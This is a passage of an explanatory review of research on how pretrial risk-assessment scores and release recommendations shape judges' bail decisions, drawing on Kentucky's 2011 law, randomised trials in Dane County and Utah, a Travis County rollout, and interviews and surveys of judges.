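Comparing Kentucky before and after June 2011 captures the combined effect of everything that changed then, including the new citation rule. People whom police now ticketed no longer appeared in the bail figures. They faced minor charges, so judges had probably released most of them easily, and the defendants who remained would be harder to release on average. If so, the 13 points would understate how much more lenient judges became towards similar defendants.

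### Comparing defendants with and without the recommendation

Albright studies the same law but tries to isolate the effect of the recommendation. She uses about 131,000 first bail decisions that district judges made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013. The period starts when the state last adjusted the tool's points and ends just before it replaced the tool with the PSA. She drops the offences for which the law required citations, so changes in whom the police arrested should not affect her results.

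She first uses a method called difference-in-differences, which here subtracts the change among high-risk defendants from the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Only the low- and moderate-risk group gained a recommendation in June 2011. If judges had become more lenient for some unrelated reason, such as crowded jails, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, so the subtraction removes any such general shift.

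Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, for whom decisions barely changed. Before the law, judges had granted it to 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group, so this is an increase of about 50%. The estimate is slightly higher in one of the paper's tables, at 16 to 17 points, which is still an increase of roughly half. The table also lists 142,466 cases, compared with about 131,000 in the text.

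These figures are close to Stevenson's. If 90% of defendants gained 15 points and the other 10% gained nothing, the average gain was 13.5 points, and she found 13. The figures also imply that judges still rejected the law's recommendation in about half of the cases where it applied.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Albright finds no sign that they were already drifting apart, but because the points changed in March 2011, she has less than three months of data from before the law, which is too little to detect a slow drift. The sudden jump in June is better evidence, since a slow drift would not produce one.

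Release without money bail became more common at every score from 0 to 13. At a score of 0, the rate rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60%. At 13, it rose by 10.1 points from 18%, a much larger increase relative to the starting rate.

Albright's other method compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the first had a recommendation for release. After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant release without money bail to defendants just below the cut-off than to those just above it.

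The recommendation cannot account for all 12.7 points, because two other things change at the cut-off. The judge hears "moderate" below it and "high" above it, and about 60% of defendants just above it have a felony conviction, compared with 40% just below. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap between the two sides was already 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, which economists call a difference-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

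Judges granted release without money bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so a gain of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. The first method found a larger gain, 10.1 percentage points, at a score of 13. Both methods find an effect, but they use different comparison groups and their estimates differ, so its exact size is uncertain.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

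Before the law, case managers didn't have to tell the judge the risk level. If some judges first heard it in June 2011, part of the 6.2 points could be due to their learning that a defendant was "moderate" risk, rather than to the recommendation.

The court records don't show what anyone said on the calls, so Albright estimates how often judges used the risk level by looking at the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that line, so any jump there should come from the label.

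| Cut-off | What changes there | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 6 points | Risk level | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 13 to 14 points | Risk level, felony convictions and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

After the law, every judge was supposed to hear the defendant's risk level, and a label of "low" instead of "moderate" made a difference of 9.9 points. Before the law, the difference was 7.9 points. If judges responded to the label in the same way whenever they heard it, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

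The law therefore introduced the risk level in about 20% of cases, and Albright subtracts a fifth of the label's effect at the upper cut-off:

recommendation effect = 6.2 − (0.2 × label effect)

The label's effect at that cut-off is unknown, but it has an upper limit. Before the law, the label and the felony convictions together produced a gap of 6.5 points. If the label produced all of that gap while reaching only 80% of cases, its full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, which leaves 4.6 points for the recommendation. If the label had no effect, the recommendation accounts for all 6.2 points.

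This range of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points is Albright's main result. It is an increase of 30–40% relative to the 16% of defendants with 14 points who got release without money bail, or about 26–34% relative to the 18% of defendants with 13 points who got it before the law.

The adjustment lowers the estimate for defendants near the upper cut-off from about 40% to between 30% and 40%, so most of the effect remains. This range isn't an adjusted version of the 50% estimate, which covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

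This calculation depends heavily on the 80%, which comes from dividing one estimate by another. The figure from before the law is imprecise because it is based on so few weeks. The 80% also relies on the assumption that judges asked for the risk level equally often at both cut-offs. If judges had heard the level in only half of cases before the law, the same arithmetic would allow a label effect of 13 points. Half of 13 is 6.5, which is more than the whole 6.2, so the recommendation might have had no effect.

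For her second check, which doesn't depend on the 80%, Albright uses people charged with misdemeanours who scored 0, about 7% of cases. They had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge could tell within moments that such a person was low risk, so hearing the words "low risk" should have given the judge almost no new information.

Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%. Together, the two checks are strong evidence that the law's instruction to release people changed decisions beyond the effect of the score. They also show that decisions had depended little on risk. Before the law, judges had detained or set money bail for about a third of people who faced a minor charge and had nothing on their record.

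### Do judges release more people when they can share the blame?

Albright explains the increase with a model in which judges want to avoid blame. Like case managers, they can get the blame for a release that goes wrong, but nobody sees the mistake when they jail a harmless person.

In the model, the judge compares two expected costs:

- the cost of money bail is the chance that it keeps the defendant in jail, multiplied by the criticism for jailing someone
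- the cost of release without money bail is the chance of pretrial misconduct, multiplied by the blame for it

The model also assumes that a judge who sets money bail takes no blame if the defendant pays and then commits a crime, since the judge's caution looks justified.

Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and a judge receives 2 units of criticism for jailing someone. The judge then expects 1 unit of criticism for setting money bail. If the defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct after release, and the judge would receive 10 units of criticism for it, the judge expects 2 units for releasing the defendant and so sets money bail.

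Now the legislature recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the law, and the blame falls from 10 units to 4. The expected blame for release drops to 0.8 units, so the judge chooses release. The judge still estimates the defendant's risk at 20%, but the highest risk the judge will accept has risen from 10% to 25%.

Release without money bail rose for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones, as the blame theory predicts. Albright tests that theory against a simpler one, in which a recommendation matters only because judges learn from it how risky the defendant is. Kentucky judges could already hear the risk level, so under the simpler theory the recommendation should have changed nothing.

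She also offers anecdotes. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail had not matched the risk assessment, which suggests that departing from a recommendation can also add to the blame.

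The results fit the blame model, but they also fit other explanations, most obviously that judges were obeying the law. The Kentucky Revised Statutes stated that courts "shall" release low- and moderate-risk defendants, and a judge who wasn't worried about bad press might comply simply because the law required it. Nearly every legislator had voted for the bill, so it would have given judges unusually good protection from blame, but it was also an unusually clear instruction. A county that prints "release recommended" on a form, without a statute requiring release, might see a much smaller response.

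Judges may also have learned about risk from the recommendation. In Albright's model, a judge can learn from the levels only how defendants compare with each other, so the judge knows that "moderate" is riskier than "low" but not how often moderate-risk people miss court. A judge who had assumed that these defendants were quite dangerous could have taken the recommendation as a sign that they weren't. Releases would then rise because the judge's prediction had changed, without any change in blame. This explanation is weaker for people charged with misdemeanours who scored 0, because judges already knew they were low risk.

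Albright's explanation of the mechanism has varied. The 2024 abstract refers to "reputational cover" for visible mistakes such as violent rearrests, and the April 2025 version refers to reduced liability. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's page is more cautious. It attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include the consequences of disobeying a statute.

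Evidence on which judges responded would help settle this. The blame model implies that the recommendation should matter most to judges with the most to lose, such as those facing a close election. If judges about to retire responded just as strongly, obedience would be a better explanation than blame. The blame model would also be less plausible if releases rose as much for charges that never make the news as for those that do.

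### Why did the effect fade?

Albright's finding of a large effect and Stevenson's finding that judges drifted back to money bail are compatible, partly because they cover different years. Albright's data end in June 2013, two years after the law took effect, while Stevenson found that more than half of the initial gain had been lost by the beginning of 2016. Albright's main estimates also average over her whole period, so they could hide some early decline in the effect.

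Stevenson told The Intercept that this happened because "judges were going back to their prior ways". Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, said that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

In July 2013, in the middle of the decline, Kentucky also replaced its old points table with the PSA, which doesn't ask about addresses or means of support. Some defendants would have received a different risk level under the new tool, and judges may have trusted the new levels more or less than the old ones. The fall in release without money bail between 2011 and 2016 therefore can't be attributed entirely to judges losing interest in the same recommendation.

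Judges might also have become harsher towards everyone, including high-risk defendants. The decline Stevenson found would then be real, but the recommendation could still have made as much difference as before, from a lower starting point. Repeating Albright's comparison with high-risk defendants through 2016 would test this, although the change in tools would make the groups harder to match.

If the recommendation did lose its influence on judges, the blame model can't explain why as it stands, because nothing in it changes over time. Judges may have stopped expecting the recommendation to protect them from blame. A judge who released someone on the state's recommendation in 2012 and was still blamed for a crime would have had little reason to rely on the legislature for protection in 2014. If that happened, money bail should have returned fastest in places where a released defendant had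 caused a scandal.

A less dramatic explanation is that judges complied while the law was new, then noticed that nobody was checking. In that case, money bail would have returned gradually across the state, with or without a scandal. This explanation fits Stevenson's description of habit better.

Kentucky avoids the problem for some low- and moderate-risk defendants by releasing them automatically, without a judge's decision. Automatic release now covers certain Class D felonies as well as misdemeanours, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*.

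## What do a randomised trial and other comparisons show about the effect of scores?

Kentucky's law changed the rules for the whole state at once, so researchers had to estimate what judges would have done without it. Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed a direct comparison. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received a PSA report in about half of the county's bail hearings and decided the rest without one. The hearings were split effectively at random, so any difference in decisions that is too large to be due to chance should come from the report.

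The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county. Imai and colleagues believe it is the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

### How case numbers decided what the judge saw

A clerk numbered cases in sequence as they entered the court's system. Court staff printed the PSA report for hearings in even-numbered cases, and their software blocked them from printing it in odd-numbered ones. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the lab chose this simple rule because the list of hearings could change minutes before court began, and because the clerk usually read out the case number, so anyone in the room could notice a missing report. No official the researchers spoke to could think of a way to manipulate the numbers.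 The two groups of defendants looked similar. Their average age was 33.8 with the report and 33.6 without it, and about 70% of each group faced a felony charge.

The printout showed the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation from the county's decision matrix. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also got copies, usually only minutes before the hearings.

Even without the report, commissioners, the judicial officers who run these hearings in Dane County, had the charges and the police officer's sworn account, and could look up state court records. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer attended every hearing, which typically lasted three to seven minutes. The trial therefore measures what the report adds to the considerable information commissioners already had.

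Commissioners mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail. With a signature bond, the defendant pays nothing to leave jail, but the county can claim a set sum if the defendant misses court, though it rarely did. With cash bail, the defendant has to deposit the full amount, because Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen. State law also allowed outright detention, but the procedure was so burdensome that nobody used it. A commissioner who wanted to keep someone in jail set a high cash bail instead.

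### More agreement, but no fewer people facing cash bail

The data from the trial's first year cover 2,262 arrests. Some people appear more than once, and a second arrest may itself result from an earlier bail decision, so researchers usually analyse only each person's first case. That leaves 1,891 cases, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, sort by what the matrix recommended and what the commissioner ordered:

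| Recommendation and decision | Report withheld (943 cases) | Report shown (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond recommended and ordered | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail ordered | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond ordered | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail recommended and ordered | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the report and 75.5% with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 9.5 points. The report almost certainly affected decisions, though it probably raised the agreement rate by less than 10 points.

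The report did not cause most of this agreement. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it, and showing them the report produced a net increase in agreement of only about one case in 18.

Commissioners ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, about 75% of cases. This is why Imai and colleagues, who looked at the same year of the trial, found little overall effect on decisions. The report made commissioners harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two shifts cancelled out. When the matrix recommended cash bail, commissioners ordered it in 43% of cases without the report and 52% with it. When the matrix recommended a signature bond, they ordered one in 85% of cases without the report and 89% with it. The first difference is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and the second is not significant.

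The final results cover all 30 months and show the same pattern. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, describe the shifts towards the recommendations as statistically significant but modest. For example, commissioners gave a signature bond to defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest in 58% of cases without the report and 45% with it. Most of the difference went to cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30% of cases. The share given larger amounts hardly changed.

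These shifts had no detectable effect on how long defendants spent in jail or how often they missed court. The share with a new arrest or charge was 28% with the report and 27% without it. The lab's best guesses are that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. These could explain why misconduct stayed the same, but not why time in jail did. A more likely reason jail time didn't change is that the changes in decisions were small, went in both directions and often involved sums that some defendants could pay. Defendants who couldn't pay could also ask another judge to review the bail.

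The comparison of misconduct also reflects how pretrial services staff set supervision levels, not just bail decisions. When a commissioner referred a defendant to pretrial services without naming a supervision level, staff took the level from the matrix if the case had a report and used their own judgement if it did not.

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who conducted most of the hearings, expected the report to affect misconduct or time in jail. When a researcher asked him in December 2019, before the lab had any results to share, how he would react if it had no effect on either, he replied, "I'd be astonished." He liked the tool, thought it improved his decisions, and noted that it used most of the factors he already considered important. That overlap may be why the tool changed so few of his decisions.

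The county ended randomisation before the final results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print the report for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

### One commissioner, who learned to guess the scores

Because Hanson heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, the trial is mostly a study of one person's decisions. The standard error of 2.0 points reflects chance differences between cases but not differences between judges, which can be large, as the wide range of agreement rates among New York City's judges suggests. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate other judges deciding the same cases, to test how much the estimated effect depends on a judge's responsiveness to the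 tool.

Hanson also told the researchers that as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing what it would have shown in cases where he had no report. He could not be sure of his guesses, because the staff who scored the PSA searched more databases than he did. But if he acted on a guess that a defendant would score 5, the PSA would have influenced a decision in the control group, making the estimated effect too small.

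Defendants who were arrested again pose a related problem. The lab assigned each hearing separately, so a commissioner might see a person's report in March and then decide that person's next case in June without one. Analysing only first arrests removes this problem, but commissioners could still learn how the tool works in general. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) analyses the repeat arrests, using a method that accounts for the fact that people re-enter the trial only if they are arrested again.

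It is also hard to say which part of the report mattered. Hanson began with the score for missing court and the missed court dates behind it, then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about. He gave less weight to the recommendation because he suspected it came from a local debate about community standards rather than evidence. Some of the effect may therefore come from a better search of the defendant's record, which staff could do without calculating a score.

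The way the court used the report may have strengthened its effect. Hanson often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with its recommendation, and he usually mentioned it when he announced his decision. If nobody brought it up, the staff member who had prepared it often did. The report might have less effect in a court where it is filed with other documents and rarely discussed.

### Utah: the same tool and much harsher judges

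The lab ran similar trials elsewhere. Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa politics site, published a document describing plans for a trial in Polk and Linn counties, with two years of random assignment and two more of follow-up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports results from Utah, with data on 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties.

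Utah judges make the first bail decision online, from documents, with no hearing and no lawyers. They see the charges, the police officer's sworn account and whatever they find in their own search of criminal records. In the trial, judges also received the PSA report for half of the defendants. Each defendant stayed in the same group for every arrest.

Without the report, Utah judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases. With it, they did so in 46.1%. The equivalent figures in Dane County were 9.4% and 7.4%. Converting the results of both trials to the same measures gives this comparison:

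| | Dane County, no report | Dane County, report | Utah, no report | Utah, report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Released without cash bail, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Released without cash bail when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Released without cash bail when the tool did not | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The report raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both Utah and Dane County. Release without cash bail also rose in Utah, by about 5 points, far more than chance would produce in a trial of this size, but it did not rise in Dane County.

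The direction of the disagreements explains the difference. Utah judges were almost always harsher than the tool when they disagreed with it, so moving towards its recommendations meant releasing more people. Dane County's commissioners disagreed with the tool in both directions, but were more often lenient. Without the report, they gave 195 people a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail, and gave 89 people cash bail when it recommended a signature bond. Moving towards the recommendations therefore meant more cash bail for some defendants and less for others.

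Even with the report, Utah judges rejected about 72% of the recommendations to release. "Release" here means only that the judge did not demand cash, and some defendants counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold or an earlier case.

### The drop at the detention line

The mid-Atlantic city has no comparison group of cases without a report, so Angelova and colleagues compare defendants just below and just above the cut-off where the tool's recommendation switches from release to detention. The share of defendants released falls by nearly 14 percentage points at that cut-off.

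As at Kentucky's upper cut-off, more than the recommendation changes at this line. The new-crime score shown to the judge also rises from 5 to 6, so the 14-point difference combines the influence of the recommendation and the score.

The drop also doesn't show which recommendation is affecting judges' decisions. A recommendation to detain may lead judges to jail people they would otherwise have released, or a recommendation to release may lead them to release people they would otherwise have jailed. Either effect would produce the same gap. The Dane County and Utah trials can distinguish between them because they show what judges did without a recommendation.

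Above all, the estimate describes only defendants near the cut-off. A recommendation is most likely to change the decision in these cases, because the scores are high enough to worry a judge but many judges would still consider release. A judge probably needs no advice to release a first-time shoplifter, and may detain someone with a long violent record whatever the tool recommends.

It would therefore be wrong to assume a 14-point effect for every defendant. The tool recommends detention in about 16% of cases. Even if changing the recommendation from release to detention lowered the release rate by 14 percentage points in all of those cases, as it does at the cutoff, the city's overall release rate would fall by only about 2 points (0.16 × 14).

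### An overnight change in Texas

On 14 January 2013, pretrial staff in Travis County, Texas, began using a research-based risk assessment tool to score most people booked into jail. The county had previously used such a tool only in a pilot lasting a few months. It had not announced the start date, so people are unlikely to have timed crimes or arrests around it. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) compare defendants booked shortly before and shortly after the change.

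The county's tool was a checklist from Ohio that requires an interview. It adds up points for age, missed court dates, past jail terms, employment, housing stability and drug abuse, and sorts people into low, moderate and high risk. Staff often turned the result into a recommendation, which they passed to the judge if it favoured release, so the system was set up to push judges mainly towards release.

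Judges became more lenient. The rate of release on a bond that required no payment rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, from a little over 60%. The share of defendants who spent more than two days in jail fell by about 3 points. Both changes appeared to be two to three times as large among poor defendants as among rich ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

These figures are averages for everyone booked after the change, including the roughly 20% whom staff did not score. If the policy had no effect on those people, its effect on scored defendants was about a quarter larger, or roughly 4 to 6 percentage points for release without payment.

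Sloan and colleagues also ran the same analysis for 910 earlier dates on which the policy had not changed. About 2% of those dates showed a larger rise in release without payment than 14 January 2013 did, and about 4% showed at least as large a fall in detention. The effects are probably real, but jumps of this size occasionally appear without a policy change.

In the published version, Sloan and colleagues (2025) find that release without payment rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, but that neither change lasted beyond two months. The 2018 version suggests that judges, who had received training on the tool around the time of its launch, may have paid attention to the scores at first and then lost interest. If so, the training may have caused some of the initial jump.

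A study's results can therefore depend on its timing. An evaluation of Travis County would have found a successful reform if it ended in March 2013, but almost no effect if it began in April. The 13-point shift in Dane County is an average over 30 months, so the effect there could also have started strong and then declined.

Research on how well a tool predicts cannot show whether its scores affect judges' decisions. In a validation study, *Allen County*, for example, Lowder, Lawson and colleagues (2020) checked whether scores from Indiana's pretrial tool corresponded to defendants' later behaviour. A tool could pass such a check even in a court where no judge looked at the scores.

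### Why do the results differ so much?

RAND attributes the tools' small effect on money bail and detention to judges often ignoring the recommendations. That fits Utah, where following every recommendation would have raised release without cash bail from 18% of cases to about 65%. But it does not fit Dane County, where the share of defendants given cash bail would have risen from about 25% to 36% if commissioners had always followed the matrix. Whether greater compliance leads to more release depends on whether the recommendations are more lenient than the judges' own decisions.

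Results also depend on what the judge receives. Kentucky's judges had usually heard the risk level before 2011, but the large change came when a statute directed them to release people. Dane County's report came with no such instruction, and the commissioner who used it most was sceptical of its recommendation. A score may well influence judges less than a recommendation does, but the comparisons outside Kentucky can't test this because the judges in them gained or lost both at once.

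The information and tools a judge had before also matter. A Dane County commissioner already had two lawyers and a court database, so the report could add little. A Utah judge working alone from a file had more to learn from it, though the agreement rate rose by about the same amount in both places. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the PSA replaced an earlier tool in 2014, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, and other policies changed with it. A before-and-after comparison there measures the combined effect of the PSA and the other changes relative to the older tool, not the effect of introducing a tool in a court that had never used one.

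Finally, the studies measure effects on different groups of defendants. The 14-point drop is for people at the edge of a recommendation to detain, while the 5.6-point figure from Dane County is an average over everyone, including many people whose outcome was never in doubt. Suppose 30 of every 100 cases are close, and the report changes the decision in 6 of those and none of the others. It then changes 20% of the decisions in close cases and 6% of all decisions.

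Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes one of these close cases in Dane County. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over an alleged assault on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the public defender asked for a signature bond. Asmus, who was presiding, said "I think it's a close call" and then ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA.

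## Why do judges follow some recommendations and reject others?

In the close case from Dane County, the commissioner ordered the signature bond that the PSA recommended, but we can't tell from the order whether he did so because of the PSA or had already decided. Researchers have mostly studied judges' reasons by asking them. The answers are good evidence of what judges notice and distrust in a tool, but weaker evidence of what changes their decisions, because people often misjudge what influenced them and judges may want to sound both independent and guided by research. The trials in Dane County and Utah show that reports change some decisions, but not why. Of the explanations below, only pressure from voters is supported by a comparison of real decisions with and without the supposed cause.

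### A decision first, then the score

*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) starts from the psychology of quick decisions. A new judge works through each case slowly, but after years of bail hearings recognises patterns and decides most cases almost automatically. This is fast but leaves room for stereotypes and other errors. The model comes from the legal scholars Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, whose experiments found that trial judges rely on intuition about as much as other professionals do. The three scholars argue that judges should check their hunches with careful thought.

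In this model, "override" therefore has the unusual meaning that judges override their own first reaction after thinking carefully. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could prompt this. A judge who is about to set bail and sees a low score has a reason to reconsider, and might then change the decision or find a reason why the score is wrong about this defendant.

DeMichele and colleagues used the model, without testing it, to interpret interviews with judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. The judges who liked the tool most tended to see it as confirming what they had already decided. One called it "fantastic" for judges who lacked the confidence to go deeper into a case, but saw no need to rely on it himself.

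Interviews with 21 New York City judges showed a similar order of events. According to *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), by the behavioural science organisation ideas42, the judges often form an impression before the hearing starts, from the court papers, the defendant's appearance and details such as whether a relative has come. They then use what they hear to build reasons for or against that impression. When the interviewers asked how likely a defendant's return to court should be to justify release on recognizance, one judge replied, "I have never thought about it that way." A judge who has no threshold for this likelihood will struggle to use a score that estimates it.

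In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting judges in two states that use the PSA to think aloud while deciding hypothetical cases. The judges typically considered the seriousness of the charge and whether it involved violence, then checked the risk factors for anything odd, and then read the recommendation. Several said they cared more about the factors than the scores. One claimed never to look at the recommendations in court.

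Survey results are more favourable. For *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (2019), DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues surveyed judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 places. Of the judges, 63% said they always or often agreed with the scores, 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations, and 80% said the PSA always or often informed their decisions.

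If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% regularly made decisions that matched the recommendations without regularly agreeing with the scores. Some may have been deferring to the tool, while others may have reached the recommended result for their own reasons. For example, a judge can doubt a score of 4 and still think release with check-ins is sensible.

### When judges say they trust the tool

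Some judges say the score helps most when it is very high or very low. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study would accept the recommendation for a defendant who scored 1 or 6, but go back to the individual risk factors for anyone who scored 3, 4 or 5. Yacoby and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found similar behaviour among lay people.

A judge who disregards mid-range scores gives the tool little influence, because those scores are the most likely to change a decision.

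Another judge in the study had nearly the opposite rule, and deferred to the decision matrix when it differed only slightly from the judge's own view, "for purposes of consistency". Under this rule, the matrix's recommendation determines the outcome of every close case. The rule also fits the finding that release drops sharply at the point where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

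### What makes judges reject a recommendation

When judges explain why they reject a recommendation, they mostly cite facts that the tool leaves out. Judges told DeMichele and colleagues that in domestic violence cases they wanted the police report, the victim's statement and any assessment of whether the violence could become lethal. Others mentioned weapons and mental illness. Such information could justify an override when the judge has it and the tool does not.

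Judges sometimes accept a prediction but reject the recommendation based on it. One judge described people who are repeatedly charged with being a public nuisance. She didn't dispute the PSA's rating that they were very likely to miss court, but she thought jailing them was counterproductive. A better prediction would not change her mind, though a matrix that offered something other than detention might.

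Judges also reject scores they have misunderstood. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study objected when a young defendant with no record scored 2 for the risk of a new arrest, apparently believing that the tool had counted the current charge as new criminal activity. The score was more likely due to the defendant's age, since the PSA adds points for being young. Had the judge known this, they might still have objected, but to the use of age.

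Court records are consistent with the interviews. When judges depart from a recommendation, RAND finds, it is often because they give criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool does. A judge's age, previous occupation and area also help predict how often the judge follows recommendations to release, but half of the variation between judges remains unexplained.

Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed one New Jersey courtroom and collected data on 330 cases. Departures from the PSA were common, and both the number of alleged offences and whether the defendant was already under monitoring predicted them. Most defendants were jailed or placed under the strictest form of monitoring, including many with lower PSA risk scores. A defendant already under monitoring may well have another open case, which the PSA already counts, so the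 judge may sometimes have counted the same fact again. These are correlations from a single courtroom, and factors missing from the data may explain the departures.

### Choosing when to mention the score

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, looks at how judges use scores to defend their decisions. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those who handled bail hearings in four large urban courts, and spent 50 hours observing one court. The study concludes that judges bring up the score when it helps them and dismiss it when it doesn't, and describes three sources of pressure behind this.

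The first is lack of time. Judges described hearings as "fast and furious", with reports arriving as the clerk called the case. In three of the four counties, many defendants had no lawyer to supply missing facts because there were too few public defenders. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said he normally wants to know why a score is high before deciding whether he agrees with it. But he found scores most useful when he had no time to read the file and so couldn't check the reason.

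Judges face a second pressure because the law requires them to protect the public and also to impose the least restrictive conditions that will work. They decide for themselves when following the score would strike the wrong balance. Judge Garcia gave the example of a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine. The defendant had a high score because of a long criminal history, and pretrial staff recommended the strictest conditions or electronic monitoring, but Garcia refused to follow the recommendation.

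Months later, Esthappan watched the judge decide six cases in 30 minutes using a standard script. The seventh defendant had a low score but faced a felony battery charge involving a high-capacity ammunition magazine. The judge interrupted the public defender to order detention and explained that the charge outweighed the score. In both this override and her earlier lenient one, she gave more weight to the current allegation than to the defendant's record.

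The third pressure is political. Judges in two of the counties stood for re-election, and in one of those counties they talked about a rule, named after the local newspaper, of avoiding any decision that could put them in the next day's paper. Like case managers, these judges feared blame mainly for releases that went wrong. Most hearings that Esthappan observed opened with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges habitually began their explanations with the word "despite."

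Esthappan argues that judges use scores selectively, mainly to justify harsh decisions. The interviews support the first claim better than the second. In one of the clearest admissions, Judge Hall said that when a victim wants someone locked up, he sometimes points to the score to justify setting a bond instead. He was using the score to defend leniency, much as Albright's blame model would predict.

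His example also shows how a score could affect a decision even if the judge only mentions it afterwards. The score changed the outcome if Judge Hall would not have dared to disappoint the victim without something to point to, but it changed only his explanation if he would have set the bond anyway. Interviews can't establish which is true, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure effects on release. A researcher could use court transcripts to count how often judges mention scores that support their decisions and how often they mention scores that don't.

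Judges' trust in the staff who prepare the assessments may also matter. Judges were more sceptical in the county where they barely knew the pretrial officers who did this work. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only four courts, which also used different tools.

### Judges follow detention recommendations more before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested how political pressure affects judges' actual decisions. They used 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019 in a jurisdiction where judges run in competitive partisan elections. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017.

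The test is a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one for Kentucky's law. It compares how the first group's decisions changed around the election with how the second group's changed over the same months. The two groups handled similar cases. In each group, 43% of defendants faced a felony charge, and the tool recommended detention for 20%.

Over the whole period, 67% of the people the tool recommended detaining and 88% of those it recommended releasing got out before their case ended. Out of every 100 people, about 13 were released against a recommendation to detain, and about 10 were detained against a recommendation to release. The 13 include people who paid money bail, so judges did not necessarily intend for all of them to go free.

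Just before the vote, judges facing re-election became "much more likely" to follow recommendations to detain, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The effect on a judge's overall release rate would be much smaller, because the tool recommends detention in only one case in five.

The timing is the strongest part of the evidence. Judges who had come to trust the tool would have no reason to stop trusting it after the election, so the temporary change is hard to explain except by the election itself. The timing also fits the idea that judges fear blame most just before an election. But with 17 judges and one election year, a few individuals could have a large effect on the result.

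The study is less clear about the role of the recommendation. Judges who wanted to avoid a scandal before the vote might have detained the same high-risk people based on their records alone, so their decisions may have matched the tool's advice without being influenced by it. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare these cases with those of similar defendants who came before the same judges without a recommendation.

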